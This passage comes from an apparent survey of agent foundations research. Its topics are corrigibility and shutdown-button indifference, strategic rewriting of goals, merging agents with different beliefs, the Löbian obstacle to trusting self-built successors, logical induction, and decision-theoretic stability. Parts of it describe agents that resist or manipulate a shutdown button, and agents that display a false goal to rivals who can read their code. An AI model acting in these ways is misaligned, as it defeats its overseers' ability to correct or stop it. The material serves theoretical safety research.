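The agent chooses the machines that don't halt, because the correction cancels the whole penalty of 1,000 and leaves them worth 1 more whether or not anyone presses the button. Without the correction, and with an even chance of a press, machines that halt would be worth 49.5 and the others −450, so the agent would build machines that halt. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the hope behind such designs, that an agent whose goal includes suspending itself after a press would add the necessary function to its own code, if it were missing, and to its successors. The uncorrected agent has that incentive but may fight over the button. The correction makes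 it leave the button alone, but it then won't accept even the slightest loss of normal utility to pass on its shutdown behaviour, as Theorem 6 of *Corrigibility* proves.

The corrected agent may also build something that presses the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5. If the agent builds a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives the plan a value of 10. The agent therefore acts as though committing to stop after tails could prevent tails.

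Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the conditional expectations differently might fix this second fault, but they considered the first harder to fix. Under a later variant, *causal indifference*, agents don't try to influence an instruction but do prepare for it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) presents Armstrong's own version as an "indifferent" agent with no motive to manipulate how it acquires its values. This version avoids the failure with the machinery, but according to Soares and colleagues, it still acts as if it had false beliefs, and so accepts bad gambles.

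Part of the difficulty is that the conditions conflict. A pure maximizer of normal utility would always skip the extra effort on the machines, so an agent can't both meet the fourth condition and behave exactly like that maximizer until someone presses the button. Somebody has to decide how much normal utility a successor's obedience is worth. That amount should be limited, because otherwise the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that everything it has built would stop.

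Holtman claims to have resolved this with a safety layer that meets all five conditions. He proves that it works in a large class of worlds without hostile forces, but concedes that a sufficiently powerful attacker could break it. He also notes that an agent in his later work provably meets the five conditions but is less corrigible than one would like. So the conditions are at best a partial definition of what a successor should inherit.

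### Changing a goal because others can see it

An agent that would resist a rewrite by its neighbour may still want to rewrite itself to influence the neighbour's behaviour. The box collector in the previous section added a desire for revenge to its goal so that a thief who read its code would stay away. Nick Bostrom, who extended Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, made an exception for agents whose goals others can see. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, go further and describe a general drive to change one's goal to cooperate, bargain, promise, threaten, and practise or resist blackmail.

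Two agents could, for example, rewrite themselves as part of a bargain. Suppose A wants boxes and can collect 4 alone, while B wants stones and can collect 4 alone. If they help each other, they can collect 7 of each, but each would do better by accepting help and giving none. If they can read each other's programs but have no other way to enforce a deal, they can both rewrite themselves to maximize the total number of boxes and stones. A approves of the change by its original goal, because it gets 7 boxes instead of 4.

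Then a quarry opens, giving the two robots the option of bringing in 20 stones and no boxes. Since 20 is more than 14, they take it. This outcome is worth nothing by A's old goal, but A no longer has that goal and won't object. A could have allowed for this before agreeing. If it gives the quarry a probability of *q*, it expects 7(1 − *q*) boxes from the deal, which is more than 4 as long as *q* is below 3/7.

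All of this requires a goal that is at least partly observable, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. An agent gains nothing by rewriting its goal if its rivals can't read its code. If they can read only part of the code, the agent may do better to display a false goal than to change its real one.

An agent may not need a new goal even when others can read its entire program. In the Precommitment game, Rob wins by committing himself for a single step and can restore his old program afterwards. A and B could likewise keep their goals and add a binding rule to help each other, provided that each could recognise such a rule in the other's program. The argument that they need a new goal assumes that no such rule is available. An environment can also reward any change, including a change to a worse way of reasoning, so the fact that a change could be rewarded gives little reason to expect it.

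Häggström (2020) presented the work as a closer look at how the theory he credits to Omohundro and Bostrom applies to agents that have to deal with other agents. The work also bears on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If intelligent agents revise their goals for strategic reasons, their intelligence influences which goals they end up with. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents in highly competitive environments might even converge on nearly the same utility function.

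The published version of Miller and colleagues' paper limits the conflict to the *strong* orthogonality thesis. According to a referee's report on *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, the strong form holds that most goals are compatible with most environments at every level of intelligence, while the weak form holds only that most goals are compatible with some environment. Competition in certain environments can refute only the strong form. Miller and colleagues add that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of such systems, and they claim only that convergence might happen.

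### A successor with several builders

A and B could combine their parts into one robot, C, that acts for both, instead of rewriting themselves. An obvious design has C maximize a sum of their utility functions with fixed weights. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this design when the builders have the same beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that the design can fail when their beliefs differ.

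The standard here is *Pareto optimality*. A policy for C is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one builder without being worse for the other, where each builder judges by its own beliefs. Critch proves that every such policy starts from some pair of weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and after observations *o* chooses the action *a* that maximizes

$$w_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

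Here *P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is the probability that the first builder assigned to those observations, given C's earlier actions, and the expectation 𝔼<sub>1</sub> uses the first builder's beliefs. So C evaluates each builder's goal using that builder's own beliefs, and it shifts weight towards whichever builder better predicted C's observations.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights. B gave the quarry a 0.8 probability of opening, A gave it 0.2, and it opens. B's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and A's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so C now values a stone four times as much as a box. If C next observes something to which A gave 0.6 and B 0.3, the weights become 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A. Small differences also add up. If one builder gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and the other gives 0.5, the first builder's weight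 rises from 0.5 to about 0.86.

An example from Critch shows that both builders have reason to accept this. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake gives each only 20.

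No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both. If Alice's weight is *r*, giving her everything scores 30*r*, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting scores 20, whatever the colour. The robot splits the cake if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to one person if *r* is outside that range. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the better policy to a bet that the robot settles.

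The proof treats the weights as if they were probabilities for a hidden coin flip, which determines whether Alice or Bob has both the correct beliefs about the world and the right goal. A Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for that imaginary situation, and each observation changes the probability of each outcome. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction, since correctly predicting the colour of a cake is no evidence that someone deserves to eat it.

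The theorem also leaves much of the bargaining open. A robot that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob would not help to build it. The theorem holds only if the builders know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from their disagreement. If the robot has to ask them for their beliefs and goals, they may gain by lying. Critch's model has a Cartesian boundary, so it doesn't cover a robot that others can copy or simulate.

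Builders are usually still around after the agent they built starts running. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob will get nothing, so he has a reason to rewrite its program if he can still reach it. Critch and Russell note that such agreements work only if people keep to them after the bets are settled. A builder who wants the agreement to hold therefore wants a robot that resists rewriting by the other builder alone, though both might want it to accept a correction they agreed on.

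C has always followed the one policy its builders chose, but someone who compared its weights before and after the quarry opened would find that boxes had lost most of their value, and might report that its goal had drifted. C would go wrong if it protected its weights instead of its policy. If the cake robot, for example, treated its initial equal weights as its goal and locked them in before looking at the cake, it would always split the cake, and Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27.

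## Proofs that a successor can be trusted

Alice and Bob choose their cake robot's whole policy in advance, so they know what it will do with a red cake and with a green one. Most builders can't do this. A camera with just 30 black-and-white pixels can produce 2^30 different pictures, about a billion, and a builder doesn't have time to work out how its successor would respond to each. If the successor is also more capable than its builder, the builder may be unable to work out even one response, because a builder that could work out every move of a better planner would plan just as well itself.

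A builder in this position has to reason about its successor in general terms. Similarly, chess players facing a much stronger program can't predict its moves, but they expect to lose because they know it searches for winning ones. Kumar and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: "One can reason only abstractly about a stronger reasoner". In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a safety problem because the first agent's reasoning about its later versions has to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent.

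Formal logic provides an exact model of this kind of reasoning. One can sometimes prove, from a program's code alone, a statement about everything the program will ever do. An agent design *tiles* if an agent of that design can approve an endless line of successors of the same design, as copies of one tile can cover a floor. The first attempts to find such a design used agents that act on proofs.

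### The Gödel machine and a simpler relative

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, starts with a program that contains a proof searcher and a formal utility function. The function takes account of both expected rewards and computing time, and the machine may rewrite even the proof searcher. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent program with a similar name, tests its rewrites instead of proving anything about them.)

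Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simpler agent with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. Like Orseau and Ring, they treat the agent's later versions as part of its environment. The agent also has a fallback policy *f*, which gives a default action for each observation. After an observation *o*, the suggester may propose another action *a*, together with a proof of

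$$EU(o,a)\ \ge\ EU(o,f(o)),$$

where *EU* is expected utility. The proof must use the axioms of some fixed theory *T*, for example ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default. The agent never has to calculate an expected utility, because the proof needs only a definition of *EU*.

Suppose robot A's default is its usual route, which brings in 5 boxes a day. Its suggester may be a huge program that nobody understands. The suggester can propose any route, but A will drive a route only if the suggester proves that the route brings in at least 5 boxes a day. As long as everything *T* proves is true, A never brings in fewer than 5 boxes a day. Fallenstein and Soares connect the two parts to Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive".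 The verifier, with a harmless default such as doing nothing, keeps the agent from being destructive, and its designers hope that the suggester will make it beneficial.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that appears when the suggested action is to build a successor. Suppose A can build C, a robot of the same design that uses the same theory *T* but has a better motor, so that its usual route brings in 6 boxes. There is a 1% chance that an accident wrecks C before it does anything. Fallenstein and Soares write the value of such an action as

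$$EU(o,a)=P(*)\,u_*+\sum_{o'}P(o')\,EU'\bigl(o',\pi'(o')\bigr).$$

Here *P*(∗) is the probability that the Cartesian boundary breaks down, as when an anvil falls on the robot, and *u*<sub>∗</sub> is the utility in that case. The sum covers everything C might observe next, π′ is C's policy, and *EU*′ is the expected utility of C's actions. A would like to reason as follows:

1. Whatever C observes, it either takes its default action or takes an action that *T* proves to be at least as good. A can establish this by reading C's code.
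2. If C takes its default action, it brings in 6 boxes.
3. If C takes another action, *T* proves that this action brings in at least 6 boxes.
4. Therefore the other action does bring in at least 6 boxes.
5. So building C is worth at least 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 boxes, which is more than the 5 that A gets by default.

Step 4 is where the argument fails. People who study A from outside accept the step because they believe that the theorems of *T* are true. A can use only what *T* proves, so *T* would have to prove

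$$\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

for each statement φ of the form "this action brings in at least 6 boxes". The box is shorthand for "*T* proves".

*Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a sufficiently strong theory *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that such a theory can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and let *S* be *T* with the extra axiom "not φ". Since *S* proves both "not φ" and □φ → φ, it proves that *T* doesn't prove φ. But if *T* doesn't prove φ, then adding "not φ" to *T* can't lead to a contradiction. So *S* proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. A contradiction that follows from *T* and "not φ" amounts to a proof of φ in *T*.

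So A gets the principle it needs only for statements that *T* proves anyway. If A could see C's action and proof in advance, it could check the proof and wouldn't need to trust C. A needs the principle for actions it can't foresee, so the principle has to cover every action C could take. One such action might be to crush all the boxes, which brings in none. For the principle to cover that action, Löb's theorem implies that *T* would have to prove that 0 is at least 6. More generally, Fallenstein and Soares say that *T* would have to prove that C's fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies.

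This is the *Löbian obstacle*. A can't avoid it by building an exact copy of itself, because the copy also uses *T*. Leaving its own code alone doesn't help either, because A then appoints itself as the successor and needs the same argument.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine meets the obstacle in two places. First, it can't prove that another Gödel machine with the same theory, *T*, is consistent, so it can't approve one as a replacement. Second, it has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing as a Gödel machine that uses *T*. But *T* can't rule out its own inconsistency, and a machine with an inconsistent theory could prove that any action is useful, so it might by luck choose the best one. The present machine can therefore never prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. This argument is informal and applies to a version of the Gödel machine that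 Fallenstein and Soares translated into their own terms.

### The button that nobody presses

If a theory includes □φ → φ as an axiom about its own theorems, then by Löb's theorem it proves everything, including falsehoods. The *procrastination paradox*, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows what can go wrong without requiring the details of formal logic.

Suppose A's goal is for a certain button to get pressed eventually. At each step, A can press the button or leave it and continue with the same program. A reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. A concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The next version of A runs the same program and also waits, as does every version after it, so the button never gets pressed.

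In the suggester-verifier design, pressing the button is the default action and is worth 1, while waiting is worth whatever the next version achieves. If A can assume that everything its successor proves is true, it can prove that the next version achieves at least 1. The verifier then approves waiting, even though waiting is actually worth 0.

An agent that uses ordinary ZFC can't complete this proof. The verifier rejects the suggestion to wait, so the agent takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC avoids the paradox. They warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring back the paradox.

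Making A impatient doesn't fix the faulty theory. If pressing the button one step later is worth only 0.9, then waiting is worse than pressing, and an agent with a sound theory will never prove that it is as good. But an inconsistent theory also proves false statements, so an agent that uses one might wait anyway.

### Chains of theories

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory than its builder's. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ZFC, and let each *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> be *T*<sub>*n*</sub> with the added axiom that whatever *T*<sub>*n*</sub> proves is true. An agent that uses *T*<sub>3</sub> can complete step 4 for a successor that uses *T*<sub>2</sub>, because the principle needed for that step is an axiom of *T*<sub>3</sub>.

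| Agent | Theory | Successors it can approve by this argument |
|---|---|---|
| First builder | *T*<sub>3</sub> | Those that use *T*<sub>2</sub> or a weaker theory in the chain |
| Its successor | *T*<sub>2</sub> | Those that use *T*<sub>1</sub> or *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| The next | *T*<sub>1</sub> | Those that use *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| The last | *T*<sub>0</sub> | None |

After three generations, the line ends with an agent that can't approve any successor that acts on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares start at *T*<sub>7</sub> and get seven rewrites, which they don't find satisfying. Starting at a higher number only postpones the end. Each successor also accepts fewer proofs than its builder, which is a strange result for an agent trying to improve itself. The theories are safe to use by the usual standards of set theory, since they are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal,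 an infinite size too large for ZFC to prove it exists.

Fallenstein had found a better sequence in 2013. Its theories are all sound (they prove only true statements), and each proves that the theorems of the *next* are true, so an agent that starts anywhere in the sequence can keep approving successors forever. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because no theory in the sequence proves that its own theorems are true. But the proofs cover only statements claiming that a computer checking one case after another would never find an exception. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" has this form, provided that a computer can calculate what happens in the world up to any given time.

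"The new plan is at least as good as the default" has to be rewritten to fit this form. Fallenstein and Soares do so with a discounted utility, where step *t* has weight γ<sub>*t*</sub> and *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is the utility of that step, between 0 and 1. The plan *a* is at least as good as the default *f* exactly when, for all numbers *M* and *N*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{M}\gamma_t\,u_t(a)+\sum_{t=M+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma_t\,u_t(f).$$

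The left side is what the plan has earned by step *M* plus the most it could still earn. With weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, any plan can earn at most 10 in total, and after 22 steps it can earn at most about 0.98 more. Suppose the plan has earned 5.6 by then, while the default would have earned 7 by some point. The plan can earn at most about 6.58 in total, which is less than 7, so a finite calculation has shown that it is worse. If the plan is at least as good as the default, no such calculation exists.

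The restriction also excludes the goal in the button story, that the button will get pressed some day. No finite record could refute that claim, so it doesn't have the required form, and this sequence doesn't justify an agent in trusting its successor about it.

Parametric polymorphism is a way to keep a single theory for every generation. The theory contains a symbol κ for a natural number that it never specifies. The rule in Kumar and Fallenstein's slides, for a version called model polymorphism, is

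$$\text{if }\kappa>0,\text{ then for every }n:\quad \Box_T\varphi(n)\rightarrow\varphi[\kappa-1/\kappa](n).$$

The brackets mean that κ − 1 replaces κ throughout φ. So when A learns that its successor has proved a statement about κ, A may believe the same statement about κ − 1.

Suppose C takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for κ steps. A can conclude that C's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. C starts one step after A, and A can check that step directly. A can therefore prove that building C is safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps, which is what A must prove before it acts. C can use the same argument, in the same theory, for its own successor.

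In exchange, A gets a weaker guarantee. It proves only that its successors are safe for κ steps, not for ever. *T* can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so A can't prove that its guarantee covers even one step. If *T* could prove this, the rule would give □φ → φ for every statement φ that doesn't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem *T* would be inconsistent. People outside the system may still take κ to be as large as they like.

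### What computers have checked

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out part of this programme in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) step by step. They worked with two copies of the logic. HOL4 checks proofs in the outer copy, and the inner copy describes that logic as a mathematical object.

Kumar and others had already shown that every theorem of the inner copy is true in any suitable model of it. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* adds a particular model and a procedure, about 1,800 lines of code, that proves that a given statement means the same in this model as it does outside. Together, these results lead from "the inner copy proves φ" to "φ is true in the model", and from there to φ itself. One simple example in the paper is the statement that 0 never comes directly after another natural number, for which the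 procedure yields the theorem that the statement is true if the inner copy proves it. The procedure also yields such theorems for false statements, because each theorem is conditional on the inner copy proving the statement.

Gödel's theorem makes this impossible without some extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, but they can't assume this again within the inner copy. An agent that relied on the basic result could therefore approve one successor but not a series of them, as with the agents in the chain of ever weaker theories.

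They explain why a line of successors matters with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update must leave the replacement mechanism alone, the designers have to establish only once that the proof checker is reliable. Each update then needs a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, plus a simple check that the mechanism is unchanged. An update that may also change the mechanism needs more, because the new mechanism will decide which later updates are accepted.

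For this case, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and all the versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. The present system installs *v* only with a proof that, for every *t*, the existence of *t* nested large cardinals implies Safe(*t*, *v*). The machine-checked theorem is that if such a proof exists, then for every *t*, Safe(*t*, *v*) holds if there are *t* + 1 nested cardinals. Installing *v* uses up one update, so with *t* + 1 nested cardinals the present system is safe for *t* + 1 updates. This has the same form as the statement required of *v*, and *v* can use the same argument for the version after it.

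Applying this to every *t* requires assuming that arbitrarily many nested cardinals exist. They would exist if there were a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind that set theorists also use. Anyone who doubts that these cardinals exist has reason to doubt the guarantee, but an agent's designers might still accept it because mathematicians have studied these assumptions for decades.

Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker, needs no such assumption. It installs a new checker only when given a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one proves, so the new checker may be much faster but can't prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested a version of HOL that would instead require a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true, which would let the system become stronger as well as faster.

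Their paper covers the logic but not a self-modifying agent. The next project aimed to build one in Botworld, which MIRI had presented partly as a place to study problems of self-reference. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that funds research on AI risk, recommended a $36,750 grant for it. Kumar and Fallenstein proposed a robot that would rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same design, where "safe" could mean, for example, that a certain other robot survives. They later reduced the aim to finding out how far theorem-proving technology was from making such a robot possible.

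By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal version of Botworld in which robots run programs in CakeML, a language whose implementation has been proved correct. They also had a suggester-verifier design for the robots, but only part of the proof that it works. To compare actions, they represented the grid with a gap in place of the robot's command, so that the suggester can prove what would happen with each command filled in.

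They ran into two difficulties that the pen-and-paper argument does not show. A general verifier would run any suggester it received, but a verified way to run new code from inside a program was still a research problem, so they pasted the suggester's code directly into the agent. The proofs were very large because each had to contain a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. Their tools' running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They never built the self-improving robot, so no Botworld game has yet tested whether such an agent can approve its successors in practice.

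### Do agents act on proofs?

Agents outside mathematics rarely prove anything before they act, and their knowledge of the physical world is uncertain. Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent that relies on logic alone is unrealistic. They study such agents anyway because a program's source code is a mathematical object, so logic suits it better than it suits the physical world, and because an agent that wanted to be extremely confident about its successor's code would probably use some formal logic. They also expect similar problems to arise without proofs. The button argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, and Fallenstein found that it applies in nearly the same form to a system that Christiano and others had designed to use probabilities instead of proofs.

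The Löbian obstacle appears even with an exact copy of an agent whose code is fully known, because that code acts on proofs in the same theory. Most of the programs that engineers verify don't do this. This difference weakens another objection, that the limits of logic might matter as little for self-improving agents as they do for software engineers, who routinely prove facts about programs even though no algorithm can do this for all programs. The objection is a good answer to the worry that some program will defeat every checker, but the Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on finding such a program.

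In one online exchange, a defender of the research asked how an emulated human brain could safely modify itself a billion times. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its values, they would survive all the changes just 37% of the time. Formal proof was the only way the defender knew to become confident enough in each change. This is a strong argument for requiring great reliability, but it supports work on the Löbian obstacle only if the part that checks the changes must also change. Another reader preferred designs with a fixed top level that can never rewrite itself, like an operating system whose updates leave the replacement mechanism alone. Such a design avoids the obstacle but can never improve its own checker. The restriction, like any ban on self-modification, would also have to cover the other systems that the agent builds.

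### Trust without certainty

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, but he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Such a proof requires an account of how an agent can be uncertain about the results of its own future calculations. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

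The usual defence of probability theory is that if people's beliefs violate its laws, a bookmaker who knows no more than they do can offer them a set of bets that they will accept and that are certain to lose them money. Demski and colleagues explain that this argument is hard to apply to questions that need only more computation to answer. Someone who has calculated the trillionth digit of π can win money from anyone who hasn't, but that doesn't make the loser irrational. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, therefore sets a weaker standard. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them, much as a market revises its prices, so that no bookmaker with a simple and quickly computable strategy can exploit it without limit.

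Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that logical inductors have a kind of self-trust. If a logical inductor assumes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 70%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 70% now. A proof-based agent can't say anything like this about its own theory. The result holds only in the long run, with an error that shrinks over time, and doesn't show how good the beliefs are at any particular moment. It also covers only beliefs, but an agent has to trust its successor's actions.

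*Understanding Trust* presents tiling theorems for agents that choose actions by expected utility. The agents follow updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations. Each self-modifying action forces the agent to give a particular response to some later observation, and each has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire its circuits with a soldering iron instead of actually rewiring them.

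The theorems all need some version of a *fairness* assumption, which resembles modification-independence. The simplest version says that utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs such an assumption, since otherwise agents could lose utility just for staying as they are. The assumption excludes Soares's HeatingUp game, where a robot does worse just because it runs hot.

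Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the resulting behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. Like Alice and Bob, the agent settles everything in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

An agent that makes one choice at a time has to trust its later decisions, but it may have trouble coordinating with itself. In one example, the agent chooses between a red and a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it chooses red in the other round with probability *q*, then choosing red is worth 5*q* and choosing green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so it prefers red whenever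 *q* is above 2/3, even though choosing green twice pays more. This agent would do better to turn itself into one that chooses its whole policy at once.

The main theorem assumes that there are no such coordination problems and that the agent reasons about its own way of deciding. Suppose a robot on Monday could solder its circuits so that it will take a certain route on Tuesday if it rains. Its possible routes in the rain are worth 4 and 7 boxes, so the forced route can't be worth more than 7. The robot knows that on Tuesday it will choose by the same rule as today, and it expects that rule to pick a route worth 7. So it has no reason to solder anything, even if it doesn't yet know which route is better.

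This argument works only if the robot values Tuesday's unknown choice as highly as it would if it knew which route that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, which they want tiling results to respect. The argument also requires that each self-modification change only one response and trigger no further modifications. They think this limit could be relaxed considerably but not removed for agents that learn, because an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change.

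*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if the robot slightly misjudges the value of its later choice. If it expects Tuesday's choice to be worth only 6.8, soldering in the better route seems to gain 0.2. This follow-up shows that the error doesn't grow in the proof, so a misjudgement of 0.2 can make self-modification look better by at most 0.2. For the design to tile, the error must also shrink towards zero as the robot learns, in every later situation that a modification might affect, because each modification affects a different one.

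Logical induction might supply this kind of learning, but it doesn't fit well with an updateless agent, which judges actions by its earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done very little computation by then. An updateless agent also has to weigh all the states of belief it might have been in. A logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement that lists all those probabilities is far longer than any of those statements, so it has no probability itself. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version that extends the inductor's beliefs to such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with a few further conditions on how beliefs fit together, an updateless agent of this kind would tile, but they haven't proved it.

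## Which decision procedures build successors like themselves

The tiling theorems in *Understanding Trust* are about agents that follow updateless decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe causal decision theory as the academic standard. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses acts by their expected causal effects. It can have a good reason to replace this rule, even if its beliefs are accurate and its goal stays the same.

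### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In a version for robots, robot A faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. A may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already read A's program, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that A would take that box alone.

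By the time A chooses, the million is either there or not. If A gives a probability of *p* to its being there, the two options are worth

$$\text{opaque box alone: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000.$$

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability *p* that the opaque box is full. The predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so A gets $1,000. A robot programmed to take only the opaque box gets $1,000,000.

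Robots that take one box do better on average than robots that take both, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, robots that take one box average $990,000 and robots that take both average $11,000.

Now suppose A can rewrite itself on Monday, the predictor reads its program on Tuesday, and A chooses on Wednesday. Rewriting itself on Monday can cause the million dollars to be in the box. A can expect $1,000 if it keeps its rule and $1,000,000 if it installs a rule that takes one box. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite, and A should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for it. So A is neither reflectively consistent nor reflectively stable, because it rejects a successor that decides as it does. The rewrite preserves A's goal, since the successor wants money just as much as A did.

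### Why the date of the reading matters

Suppose a second predictor copied A's program on Sunday and filled another pair of boxes that day. Nothing A does on Monday can affect their contents. A successor that took only the opaque box from this pair would give up $1,000 for nothing, so A writes a successor that treats the two pairs differently.

| When the predictor read A's program | What the successor takes | What it gets |
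|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| After the rewrite | The opaque box alone | $1,000,000 |

The Sunday predictor can work out from the old program what A will write on Monday, so it leaves its opaque box empty.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, the successor always does what would have been best by a causal calculation made at the moment of the rewrite. It does well in problems of this kind that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it.

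The same thing happens when a robot faces its own copy. Suppose two identical robots each decide once, without communicating, whether to cooperate. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A causal robot that can rewrite itself before it is copied makes itself cooperate with its copy, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it doesn't change itself. It now assumes that the copy will cooperate with some probability *p* whatever it does itself, so cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. The copy calculates the same way, so both defect and get 1 each.

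This makes an agent vulnerable to anyone with an old copy of its code. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. An agent that would do this is safe, because the researcher can tell from the original code that it would refuse. But a causal agent sees that its rewrite can't affect a prediction based on the old code. If it expects the virus to come anyway, refusing would cost it $150 million instead of $100 million, so it might pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

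Evidential decision theory, the main rival, rates an act by the outcomes the agent would expect on learning that it had performed the act. An agent that follows it takes one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there, but the theory isn't stable either. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows the truth and can predict the agent demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Agents that pay lose an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while agents that refuse lose an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An evidential agent that could rewrite itself before any demand arrived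 would therefore make itself refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the system. An agent that starts with causal decision theory would improve on it, but wouldn't arrive at a satisfactory procedure.

### Procedures meant to need no rewrite

One of the two ideas in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is to choose a whole policy in advance and stick to it, even if a later observation makes another act look better. If an agent's policy is to refuse all blackmail, a blackmailer who can predict this won't make any demands. This idea doesn't help by itself in Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer bases the prediction on the agent's old code.

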